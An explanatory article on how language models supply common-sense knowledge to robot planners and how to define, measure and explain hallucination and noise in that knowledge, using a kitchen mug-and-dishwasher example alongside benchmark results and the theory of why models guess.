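# Hallucination and noise in the knowledge that language models give to robots

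## What robots ask language models for

A household robot needs a lot of everyday knowledge to follow even a short instruction. It needs to know, for example, that dirty mugs go in the dishwasher, that milk is usually in the fridge, and that the fridge door has to be open before the milk can come out. Since about 2021, roboticists have tried to get this knowledge from *large language models*, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answers are usually sensible for kitchens in general, but they can be wrong about the kitchen the robot is in. A plan might include loading a dishwasher that does not exist. Researchers call such an answer a *hallucination*.

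Most of this research concerns *embodied agents*, which are real or simulated robots that perceive a place and act in it. The *scene* consists of the objects in that place, their states, and their relations to each other.

### Everyday knowledge without hand-written rules

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. During training, it receives passages from a very large collection and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares this prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the network slightly, so nobody has to label the data. To write an answer, the finished model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, and many current models also accept images.

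A network that learns to predict text well also learns facts about the world. *Language Models as a Knowledge Source for Cognitive Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2021) uses the example "the washing-machine box is", which a model may complete with "heavy". That is a good guess about such boxes in general, but the model can't determine from its training text whether the box in front of the robot still contains a washing machine.

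The older ways of giving a robot knowledge were slow. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes classic control engineering, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the system and design a controller for one specific task. This works well in predictable surroundings, but a new task means reprogramming. Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, stores common sense as hand-curated logical statements. A person can also teach a robot in conversation, but Wray and colleagues, who had worked on such robots, note that the robot needs everything explained, which is tedious for the teacher.

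A language model contains far more knowledge than a hand-built collection, and a robot's software can query it in plain English. But nobody knows where a particular piece of that knowledge came from or how reliable it is. Zhu and Simmons (2024), in *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, call it "noisy general knowledge". They used it to fill in a *cognitive architecture*, a reasoning program that is easy to inspect and update but takes a lot of manual work to set up. On simulated kitchen tasks, the resulting agent was more efficient than one that relied entirely on a language model.

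### A mug, a dishwasher and a robot with one hand

Suppose a person tells a kitchen robot, "Put the mug in the dishwasher." The robot has wheels, a camera and one arm with a gripper. A *skill* is an action the robot can already carry out, and a *precondition* is a fact that must be true before an action can succeed.

The scene contains:

- a mug, empty and dirty, on the table;
- a dishwasher under the counter, closed;
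- an empty sink, with a dish rack beside it that holds one clean glass;
- a cupboard, closed;
- a fridge, closed.

The robot has these skills:

- go to a place;
- look around for an object;
- pick up an object (precondition: the object is within reach and the gripper is empty);
- put the held object in or on something (precondition: if there is a door, it is open);
- open or close a door (precondition: the robot is in front of it and the gripper is empty).

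A second kitchen is identical, except that a set of drawers stands where the dishwasher was. The robot receives the same instruction there.

Several programs work between the instruction and the movement. Perception software turns camera images into a description of the scene. A planner combines this description with the instruction and produces a list of steps. Each step calls a skill, which generates a motion, and motor controllers carry the motion out. Song, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models*, write the planning stage as

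A_plan = f_plan(o, l),

where *o* stands for the robot's observations and *l* for the instruction in language. If a planner receives *l* without *o*, it has no way to tell the two kitchens apart, and will plan for a dishwasher in both.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) lists three jobs that a language model can do in this chain: translating a person's words into symbols that the robot's software understands, supplying general and common-sense knowledge, and translating symbols back into words. There are four kinds of common-sense knowledge, and each enters the chain at a different point.

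### Goals, steps, places and affordances

A robot needs a *goal state*, the arrangement of objects that counts as finished, before it can plan. The instruction "Tidy the kitchen" specifies almost none of this, whereas "Put the mug in the dishwasher" leaves out only whether the door should be shut and the machine running. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) had a simulated robot in an office kitchen ask OpenAI's GPT-3 model for the missing part. The robot's software wrote a prompt with one worked example (delivering a package to an office), followed by the new task, the robot's location and one visible object. For a plastic bottle on the counter, GPT-3 returned the goal that the bottle is in the recycling bin. For a glass in the dish rack, it first proposed that the glass is in the dishwasher and the dishwasher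 is on. The human instructor rejected this proposal, which was wrong because a glass in a dish rack has presumably just been washed. The next proposal, that the glass is in a closed cupboard, was right, though GPT-3 gave it a lower probability.

A robot uses the *steps* at the planning stage. For the mug, a typical written answer would be to pick up the mug, walk to the dishwasher, open it, put the mug in, and close it. This looks right to a person, but the one-armed robot gets stuck at the third step because its gripper is holding the mug. It has to open the dishwasher before picking up the mug. Steps are also the part of the answer that a robot can most easily do without. Given a goal and a correct description of what each action does, an ordinary search program can try sequences of actions until one reaches the goal. Kirk and colleagues found this sufficient for many tasks, although it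 becomes impractical when the robot has many possible actions or the solution is long.

If the mug is not in view, the robot needs a guess about *where it is likely to be*. The guess comes between perception and planning and gives the robot an order in which to search, such as table, sink, cupboard. Wray and colleagues told GPT-3 that a robot in an office should look for packages in the mail room, then asked where it should look in a warehouse. The reply, "the shipping department", describes warehouses in general, but a particular building may have its packages somewhere else. A wrong guess of this kind often does little harm, since the robot can go and look.

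The last kind concerns *affordances*, which are what a given robot can do with a given object in its present state. The robot needs this knowledge, along with the preconditions, when it turns a planned step into a call to a skill. Wray and colleagues asked RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, to complete "A robot can ___ a package", and its suggestions included "open", "deliver", "carry" and "sniff". None of these suggestions is specific to the robot that needs the answer. Context helps somewhat. RoBERTa completed "A bay is used for ___" with "navigation" and "fishing" when given the sentence alone, and with "storage" and "loading" when the words "warehouse robot" came first.

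Even recent models can identify an object but handle it badly. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an October 2026 article in the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, described a simulated test in which a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that the lift failed. With an added hint to hold the pot by its handles, the robot lifted it steadily with both hands.

### The first experiments

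According to Psiris and colleagues, the earliest robots with pretrained language models, from about 2018 to 2021, used them to help with perception and with interpreting requests, while a hand-engineered pipeline still determined the robot's behavior. In 2021, Wray and colleagues proposed also using the models as a source of knowledge about the task itself. Their paper is a research plan with a hypothetical robot but real GPT-3 outputs. It describes a cycle in which the agent notices a gap in its knowledge, prompts the model, interprets and tests the reply, stores the result, and keeps refining it in use.

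They had the least to offer on the testing step. Given the same prompt about a warehouse's working hours repeatedly, GPT-3 produced four different endings, including that staff "can't arrive at the start of their shift". They also noted the limit that matters most for the kitchen robot, which they called *situatedness*. Language models and Cyc both have general knowledge, but neither contains anything about the agent's current situation, body or plans.

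Experiments followed quickly, mostly in simulated homes, where a failed plan breaks nothing. Three simulators come up again and again:

- VirtualHome represents household activities as short programs built from simple actions such as "walk" and "open".
- BEHAVIOR, from Stanford University, defines household activities by logical conditions that must hold at the start and at the end.
- AI2-THOR, from the Allen Institute for AI, provides interactive 3D rooms where an agent can move, open and use objects.

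Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, used VirtualHome to test whether a language model could plan household tasks without extra training. They gave the model one worked example and the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and collected plans for 88 tasks. They measured *correctness* by asking ten people to answer yes or no to whether the steps would complete the task, and *executability* by running the plans in seven simulated homes. A plan was executable if the simulator could match every step to one of its 42 actions and to objects it recognized, and each step's preconditions held.

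| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 7.79% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 with translation | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters) | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| Codex with translation | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| People | 100% | 70.05% |

GPT-3's plans thus looked slightly better than the human ones, but fewer than one in twelve would run. The people, however, had written their plans in a graphical interface with a fixed set of actions, which limited what they could express. Many of GPT-3's failures came from wording. The simulator could not split "microwave the chocolate milk" into a known action and a known object, and it required "switch on TV" where a model might write "open TV". High executability does not by itself show that plans are good, since GPT-2, a much smaller model, reached 39.40% largely by repeating the example from the prompt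 whatever the task was.

The "translation" in the table is a repair for the wording. A second language model converted each of the simulator's 47,522 allowed steps into a vector, a list of numbers that comes out similar for phrases with similar meanings. Whenever the planning model proposed a phrase *â*, the program compared it with each allowed step *a* and chose the step with the highest score

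C(â, a) + β · P(â),

where *C* is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, *P* is the planning model's average log probability for its own phrase, and *β* is a weight. The chosen step replaced the original phrase in the prompt before the model continued, so that later steps built on something the simulator could do. The program also picked the worked example most similar to the new task.

Executability rose about ninefold for GPT-3, but correctness fell by almost 12 percentage points. Some of the loss came from the method reducing phrases that contain several actions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", to a single step. Other plans stopped early because no allowed step was close enough. The model received no observation of the scene (in the notation above, it had *l* but no *o*), and the translation step gave it a vocabulary but no information about what was in the room.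 Later in 2022, Google's SayCan system connected a language model to the skills of a real robot and weighed each suggestion by whether the robot could carry it out.

### Language models and robots in late 2026

Two designs are now common. In one, a reasoning model writes the plan and passes it to a *vision-language-action model*, which turns images and instructions into robot movements. *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) says many humanoid robots divide the work this way. Google DeepMind announced the next version of its vision-language-action model on November 10, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable so far, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety.

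In the other design, a general-purpose language model operates the robot itself, usually by writing and running code. The goal, the steps and the guesses about objects are mixed together in that code, so other software can't inspect them one by one as separate answers.

Anthropic's experiments with a four-legged robot show how fast this approach has developed. In August 2025 the company split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program the robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to the company's Claude model took about half as long as the other. In the second phase, reported in *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked without a human programmer. It took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both teams had finished,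 which had taken the teams 181 and 361 minutes. Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball, because it could position the robot behind the ball but could not control the push well enough. The tasks it completed quickly were largely programming, such as connecting to a camera or detecting the ball, and required little knowledge of what a particular room contains.

General language models have since overtaken models built for robots on some rankings. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that sells robot evaluations, ranks language models first and second on its index of robot-control benchmarks. It also reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

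The closest match to the mug example is a dishwasher task in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code that it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and Astra made no mistakes on the toy piano or the abacus. In the dishwasher task, the robot had to take a dish from the table and put it in the dishwasher rack. Across all the models, the dish ended up in the rack in five of 90 episodes. The dishwasher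 was always present and the instruction named it, so missing knowledge of the room can hardly explain most of these failures. Difficulty grasping and placing the dish probably explains more of them.

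## What counts as hallucination and what counts as noise

An AI hallucination usually means false or misleading output that a program presents as fact, such as a citation to a book that nobody wrote. This definition doesn't quite fit a kitchen robot. "Dirty mugs go in the dishwasher" is true of most kitchens that have a dishwasher, and nobody would object if a chatbot said it to a person. But it is useless to a robot in a kitchen without one, and whether it is false depends on which kitchen it is about.

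Researchers who study text have a similar problem. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks for the address, the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on factual questions might call it correct.

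Liu and colleagues argue that any definition needs three things: a *reference world* that settles what is true, a *view* (the part of that world the model can observe), and a *conflict policy* for sources that disagree. Each claim *c* in the output then has one of three values,

T(x, c) ∈ {true, false, unknown},

where *x* is the input. The output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. For the mug task, the reference world is the kitchen, the view is whatever the camera has captured so far, and the kitchen overrides the instruction. A person who says "dishwasher" does not thereby create one.

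An action can also imply a claim. In another of their examples, a user tells a software agent to click "Submit" on a payment page that has only the buttons "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click a submit button, its output presupposes a button that does not exist. Similarly, a plan that begins "open the dishwasher" presupposes a dishwasher that the second kitchen does not have.

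In *A Graph-to-Text Approach to Knowledge-Grounded Response Generation in Human–Robot Interaction*, Walker, Ultes and Lison (2023) judged a robot's answers by whether they were true of the physical environment, even where the robot's own record of it was wrong. The robot, a humanoid, kept its record of objects and places as a graph. People in the study toured an office with it, then asked it about what it had observed and rated its answers.

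A model's general knowledge can conflict with what is in a room, even when the room is in full view. In *ECBench*, Dang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) wrote questions about videos of indoor scenes, including one in which a toothbrush lies next to a stove. They attribute many wrong answers about such scenes to over-confidence in common sense. Without the videos, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 28% on questions about static scenes but only 5% on questions the researchers designed to contradict common sense. They also describe over-confidence in the user's words, where a model accepts a reference to something that isn't there.

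### Exact definitions

For a robot, a hallucination is model output that asserts or presupposes an object, state or ability that the scene or the robot does not have. The scene is the actual room, whether or not the robot has a correct description of it.

*Noise* is a broader measure. It is the share of a model's answers that the agent cannot correctly use, whatever the reason:

noise = unusable answers / all answers.

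Suppose a model gives ten answers about the mug in the second kitchen. Four are usable, two involve a dishwasher, three contain words that the robot's software can't interpret, and one puts the mug somewhere the user doesn't want it. All six unusable answers are noise (60%), but only the two that involve a dishwasher are hallucinations (20%).

Whether an answer is usable depends on the robot and its user. *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) lists four requirements. The robot's software must be able to interpret the answer, the robot must be able to identify the things the answer mentions, the actions must suit the robot's body, and the result must match the user's preferences. In a simulated kitchen, 13% of the responses from a broad search met all four, so 87% were noise by this standard.

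### Five ways for an answer to fail

Answers about the mug can fail in at least five ways:

| Failure | Example from the mug task | Hallucination or only noise? |
|---|---|---|
| False anywhere | "A dishwasher door opens only while the machine is running." | Hallucination |
| True in general, false here | "Open the dishwasher," in the kitchen that has drawers instead | Hallucination |
| True here, but outside the robot's vocabulary or skills | "Put the mug in the dish machine," when the software knows only the name "dishwasher" | Only noise |
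| Correct knowledge, misperceived scene | Perception software labels the drawers as a dishwasher, and the model plans to open it | Hallucination by the whole system |
| Feasible, but not what the user wants | "Put the mug in the sink," when the user asked for the dishwasher and there is one | Only noise |

The ordinary definition easily covers the false rule about dishwasher doors. It fits "open the dishwasher" less well, because that step would be sensible in the first kitchen.

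Missing skills are harder to classify than missing words. "The mug should be rinsed first" may be good advice even if the robot has no rinsing skill, and then the answer is only noise. But a plan that has the one-armed robot open the dishwasher while holding the mug is a hallucination about the robot's body, because it assumes a free hand. The distinction depends on whether the answer describes how the task is usually done or what this robot should do.

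The mistake with the mislabeled drawers comes from the perception software. The language model adds nothing false to the description it receives, and a better language model would produce the same plan. But the plan still relies on a dishwasher that isn't in the room. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) has a separate category for such errors, *perception hallucinations*. Its other categories are hallucinations of reasoning, execution, memorization and communication.

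The survey's overall definition is much wider. It covers "fictitious or erroneous operations" in agents, which could include many failures that don't stem from a false claim. Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly. On their account, an agent with correct beliefs makes a planning error if it chooses a bad action and an instruction-following error if it ignores the goal. Putting the mug in the sink is an instruction-following error. The narrower usage is more helpful to an engineer, because better information about the room won't fix a plan already based on correct beliefs about it.

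A plan can avoid hallucination and still be bad. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model told to turn on a washing machine in a scene that contained only a bathroom and a shower. It planned to turn on the shower. Everything in the plan existed, but the model should have declined.

### A test that a program can apply

Chakraborty and colleagues needed a definition that a program could check across thousands of outputs. They start with a written description of the scene, which lists each object with its present state and its possible states. In the first kitchen, the entry for the dishwasher might read:

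(dishwasher, closed, {open, closed, on, off}).

The language model receives this description with the instruction and returns goals in a logical notation. A goal can specify an object's state, such as (dishwasher, closed), or a relation between two objects, such as (mug, inside, dishwasher). Other software then works out the steps to reach these goals.

Let *O* be the set of objects in the scene and *S* the set of allowed states. For an input *x* and an output *y*, let F_obj(y) and F_state(y) be the objects and states that the output mentions. The definition is

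H(x, y) = 1 if some object in F_obj(y) is not in *O*, or some state in F_state(y) is not in *S*; otherwise H(x, y) = 0.

The goal (mug, inside, dishwasher) gives H = 0 in the first kitchen and H = 1 in the second, because "dishwasher" is not in the second kitchen's *O*. One invented name is enough to make H = 1, however long the output is.

In the formula, Chakraborty and colleagues define *S* as the set of all states that any object can have. Taken literally, this would permit the goal (mug, open), since "open" is a possible state of the dishwasher. In their examples, however, they compare each state with the list for that particular object, which is the stricter and more sensible reading.

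Even on the stricter reading, the test misses some false statements. If a model's output describes the dirty mug as clean, H is 0, because "clean" is a possible state of a mug. The test has to allow this because a goal describes how things should be after the task. False relations between real objects, such as (dishwasher, inside, mug), also pass.

The test also has the opposite fault of counting some noise as hallucination. Chakraborty and colleagues give three examples of invented states: a chair that is "ARRANGED", trousers that are "INSIDE", and a coffee filter that is "INSIDE coffee_maker". The user had asked for chairs around a table, clothes in a washing machine and a filter in a coffee maker. The resulting goals are noise by the definitions above, because they use words that the notation doesn't allow in that position but don't say anything false about the room.

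### CHAIR and POPE

H is either 0 or 1, so researchers use other measures to express how much of an output is invented. Chakraborty and colleagues adapted two from research on images.

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). One version gives the fraction of the objects in a caption that are absent from the image, and another gives the fraction of sentences that contain an absent object. For robots, Chakraborty and colleagues apply the first version to goals, with the scene description in place of the image:

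C_t = |{hallucinated t}| / |{all t mentioned}|,

where *t* stands for either objects or states.

Suppose the model produces this plan in the second kitchen: "Take the mug from the table and put it in the dishwasher. Then put the clean glass in the cupboard." The plan names five objects: the mug, the table, the dishwasher, the glass and the cupboard. Only the dishwasher is absent, so

C_O = 1 / 5 = 20%.

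If the model writes only "Put the mug in the dishwasher", it names two objects and C_O rises to 50%, although the mistake is the same. So a model can lower its score by mentioning more real objects. The score also depends on which words the scoring program recognizes as objects. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIR needs a list of object categories in advance.

POPE, or Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, avoids the problem of length by asking yes-or-no questions. In the original version, from Li and colleagues' *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), the tester shows a model an image and asks, for example, "Is there a chair in the image?" It matters a great deal which absent objects the tester asks about. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes the three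 standard choices: random objects, objects that are common in general, and objects that often appear together with the ones in the image. For an image of a kitchen without a dishwasher, a dishwasher would be a good choice of the last kind.

Chakraborty and colleagues changed what the questions are about. They ask whether the model's *output* mentions an object that they know to be absent from the scene, such as "Is a washing machine mentioned?" The score is

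P_O = |{non-existent objects mentioned}| / |{questions about non-existent objects}|.

If the tester asks only about the dishwasher, the mug plan scores 100%. If the tester also asks about a microwave, a toaster and a kettle, none of which the plan mentions, it scores 25%. The same plan can therefore score 20%, 25% or 100%, so a hallucination rate means little without the measure used to calculate it. POPE also misses any invented object that the tester didn't ask about. If the model added a dish brush that wasn't there, P_O would stay the same, but C_O would rise to two out of six, or 33%.

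Both measures need care with refusals. Given the task "Pick up phone" and a scene with only a stereo and a trash can, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that the phone was not in the list and returned empty goals. Chakraborty and colleagues treat this as the correct response. A program that searched the whole reply for names of absent objects would find "phone" and count a hallucination, so the program should search only the goals.

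### A different name, and something to avoid

Synonyms produce a similar conflict between the test and common sense. In one example, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the words "soap", "bucket" and "sink" in the scene description with "detergent", "pail" and "basin", but left the instruction unchanged. The model returned two goals, one with the bucket next to the basin and the other with the detergent inside the pail. This counts as a hallucination because the scene list has no "bucket".

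A person would find nothing false in the answer, because the pail is a bucket. But a program that looks up objects by name would not find the bucket, or might treat the bucket and the pail as two things. A table of synonyms might be enough to fix this failure of vocabulary. Such failures can have a large effect on measured hallucination rates. On tasks in VirtualHome, GPT-4o had a CHAIR score of 22.6% after the researchers substituted synonyms, compared with 7.6% after they removed an object that the task needed.

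The researchers also mentioned absent objects in instructions as distractions. One instruction was to place books on a shelf and "not to bump into the printer", in a scene with two books, a shelf and no printer. The model's output included the goal of not touching the printer and gave the printer an identification number in the style of the real objects, so H = 1 under the formal definition.

We can reasonably call this a hallucination, since the output presupposes a printer. The goal is harmless, though, because a robot can't touch a printer that isn't there, so this is an unusual hallucination that adds no noise. If the rest of the output is right and the software tolerates the extra name, the robot can carry out the task.

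There may even be a good reason to keep the extra goal. Suppose the user says, "Put the mug in the dishwasher, and don't knock over the vase," but the robot has not seen a vase. The user may know about one around the corner. A model that drops the warning because the vase isn't in the list would get a better score, but the robot might then break the vase.

### Objects that the robot has not seen

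The formal test treats everything outside the scene list as absent. Logicians call this a *closed-world assumption*. It is safe when the researchers write the list themselves and decide what the scene contains. A real robot builds its list from what its camera has captured, and the list can differ from the room in both directions:

| | In the room | Not in the room |
|---|---|---|
| **In the scene list** | The mug on the table | A "dishwasher" that is really a set of drawers |
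| **Not in the scene list** | A dish towel in a closed drawer | A dishwasher that the model invented |

Suppose the model's plan for the second kitchen is to wash the mug in the sink and dry it with the towel in the drawer. The drawer is closed and the towel is not in the list, so H = 1, but the plan is correct if the drawer does contain a towel. With the mislabeled drawers, H = 0 although the plan can't work. The only way to judge both plans correctly is to compare them with the room itself, as in Walker and colleagues' study, which requires someone who knows what is in the room.

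Researchers who study image captions already had terms for part of this difference. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji et al., 2022) calls an object hallucination *intrinsic* if the object is definitely not in the image, and *extrinsic* if the image doesn't show whether the object exists. By these definitions, the invented dishwasher is intrinsic once the robot has looked along the whole counter, while the towel is extrinsic until someone opens the drawer.

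It is less clear whether an extrinsic claim counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues (2025) count only false claims, so a lucky guess about the towel would not qualify. Their later benchmark, *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. It uses text-based worlds in which the researchers control exactly what a model can observe. Some questions are about rooms the model has not seen. The correct answer to these is "can't determine", and a definite answer counts as a hallucination even if it matches what is in the room.

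The two rules are easier to reconcile if a definite answer also implies that the evidence is sufficient. When a model guesses, that implied claim is false even if the guess is right. The stricter rule seems better for a robot, because its program can't rely on lucky guesses.

Models can follow this rule well in simple settings. In the grid-based worlds of *HalluWorld*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 0.1% of the questions about uncertainty incorrectly, compared with 23.1% when the questions were about long records of work on a computer. Neither setting involves a physical robot, but a robot's record of everything it has seen in a house would also be long and incomplete.

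The wording of an answer matters too. Liu and colleagues stress that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. "The towel is in the drawer" goes beyond what the robot has seen, whereas "look for a towel in the drawer" assumes only that the drawer exists. If the drawer is empty, the robot loses a few seconds, as long as its software stored the towel's location as a guess.

How much an object's absence from the list means also depends on the object. A dishwasher is large and usually stands under a counter, so a robot that has seen the entire counter has good evidence that there isn't one. A towel could be in any of several closed places, so not having seen one is weaker evidence. To tell these cases apart, the robot's software needs a record of where the robot has looked as well as a list of what it found.

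## Why a model guesses instead of saying it does not know

If a planner has no information about the second kitchen, the best reply to the mug instruction is something like "I can't tell whether there is a dishwasher." Language models often write a plan to open one anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a widely discussed explanation for such guesses, based on two separate arguments, one about how a model learns from text and one about how people grade it afterwards.

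### Writing true statements and recognizing them

The first argument is about the *base model*, a network that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. A program that writes only true statements has to rule out the false ones, so writing is at least as hard as judging. Vempala, one of the four authors, told Georgia Tech that "if the model can't tell fact from fiction, it will hallucinate".

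The argument rests on these premises:

1. Every plausible statement is either valid or an error. Let |V| be the number of valid statements and |E| the number of errors.
2. The training text contains only valid statements. Real text is full of mistakes, so this premise favors the model.
3. Training brings the model's probabilities close to the frequencies in the text. Nothing in the process labels a statement true or false.

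Kalai and colleagues then set the model a judging test, which they call *Is-It-Valid*. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model's own probabilities supply the verdicts. A statement counts as valid if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise as an error. Let err_iiv be the share of wrong verdicts and err the probability that the model writes an error. Then

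err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term δ measures *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the source text that does.

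The proof deals with the two kinds of wrong verdict separately. If the test accepts an error as valid, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. If the test rejects a valid statement, the model gives it a low probability, at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model writes low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the source text. Valid ones can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the other low-probability statements it writes must be errors.

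We can expect δ to be small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would push it that way. Measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4 fit this, since the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after further training.

### A hundred birthdays

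Suppose the only possible statements give the birthday of one of 100 people, who are equally likely to come up. With 365 possible dates for each person, there are 100 valid statements and 36,400 errors. The model's training text covered 80 of these people, and the model has learned their birthdays, so it writes each correct statement about them with a probability of 1/100. The model can also name the other 20 people but has not learned their birthdays, so it spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about them.

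Each of those 7,300 statements has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The test therefore rejects them all, including the 20 that are true. Those 20 make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. The known birthdays account for 80% of both the source text and the model's output, so δ is zero, and

err ≥ 2 × 10% − 100/36,400 ≈ 19.7%.

The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

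The model could avoid every error by never mentioning the other 20 people. But the known birthdays would then make up all of its output instead of 80%, δ would rise to 20%, and the bound would fall below zero. So under the formula, a model can make no errors only if it matches the text poorly.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can list the birthdays missing from a real training collection, so Kalai and colleagues estimate what share is missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, roughly one in five of the next sightings will be of a new species. For a model, the *singleton rate* sr is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples *N*.

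For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with at least 99% probability

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%, less δ. With only a thousand examples, the correction for sample size is larger than 100% and the formula gives no useful bound.

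The number of once-seen facts indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data, not which facts the model will get wrong. A model might memorize every once-seen fact and still make errors about people it has never read about. The result also depends on the facts being arbitrary. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows rules, but no rule connects a person's name to a birthday.

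### When a guess pays

Developers could use later training to teach a model to say "I don't know". The paper's second argument is that this has only partly worked because most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so admitting ignorance scores the same as being wrong. *Nature* published a version of the paper in April 2026 under a title that emphasizes this argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

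Let *q* be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Under right/wrong scoring, a guess earns *q* points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a guess pays even at odds of 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error, and stating this rule in the question. A guess then earns an average of

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

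which is above zero only if *q* is greater than *t*. The table compares a random guess at a birthday with a guess that has a 70% chance of being right:

| Scoring rule | Penalty for an error | Random birthday | 70% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong | 0 | +0.003 | +0.70 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | +0.40 |
| t = 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −0.20 |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −2.00 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

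Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". This scoring can greatly affect how models rank. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but with one point deducted for each error, it scores −51 and the newer model scores −4.

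*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a write-up of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT in March 2026, describes a more direct experiment. Four leading models from 2025 each answered the SimpleQA questions twice. A cautious version of each model returned the first answer if the model judged that the two agreed, and "I don't know" otherwise. The cautious versions produced fewer hallucinations but also fewer correct answers. When the questions didn't state the scoring rule, each cautious version scored lower than the original model. When the questions stated that abstaining earned partial credit, every model abstained more often and the cautious versions scored higher than the originals.

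These results show that common tests favor models that guess, and that models respond to a stated rule. It is less clear how much of a finished model's guessing comes from developers trying to raise test scores. The two OpenAI models differ in other ways besides how their developers graded them, and the lecture experiment changed the prompts, not the training.

### From birthdays to kitchens

Kalai and colleagues don't discuss robots, so applying their arguments to a kitchen is an inference. The contents of a particular kitchen, much like an obscure person's birthday, are almost never in the training text, and even if they were, the kitchen could have changed since. A planner without scene input can therefore only abstain or report what kitchens typically contain.

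The formal bounds don't cover this case directly, because Kalai and colleagues exclude errors that depend on context outside the prompt, such as when a user asks about phones and means landlines. But one of their simpler results applies well here. In it, a primitive model that predicts each word from the previous two has to complete the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Its input is "out of" in both cases, so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Similarly, a planner that receives the instruction without an observation can't distinguish the two kitchens.

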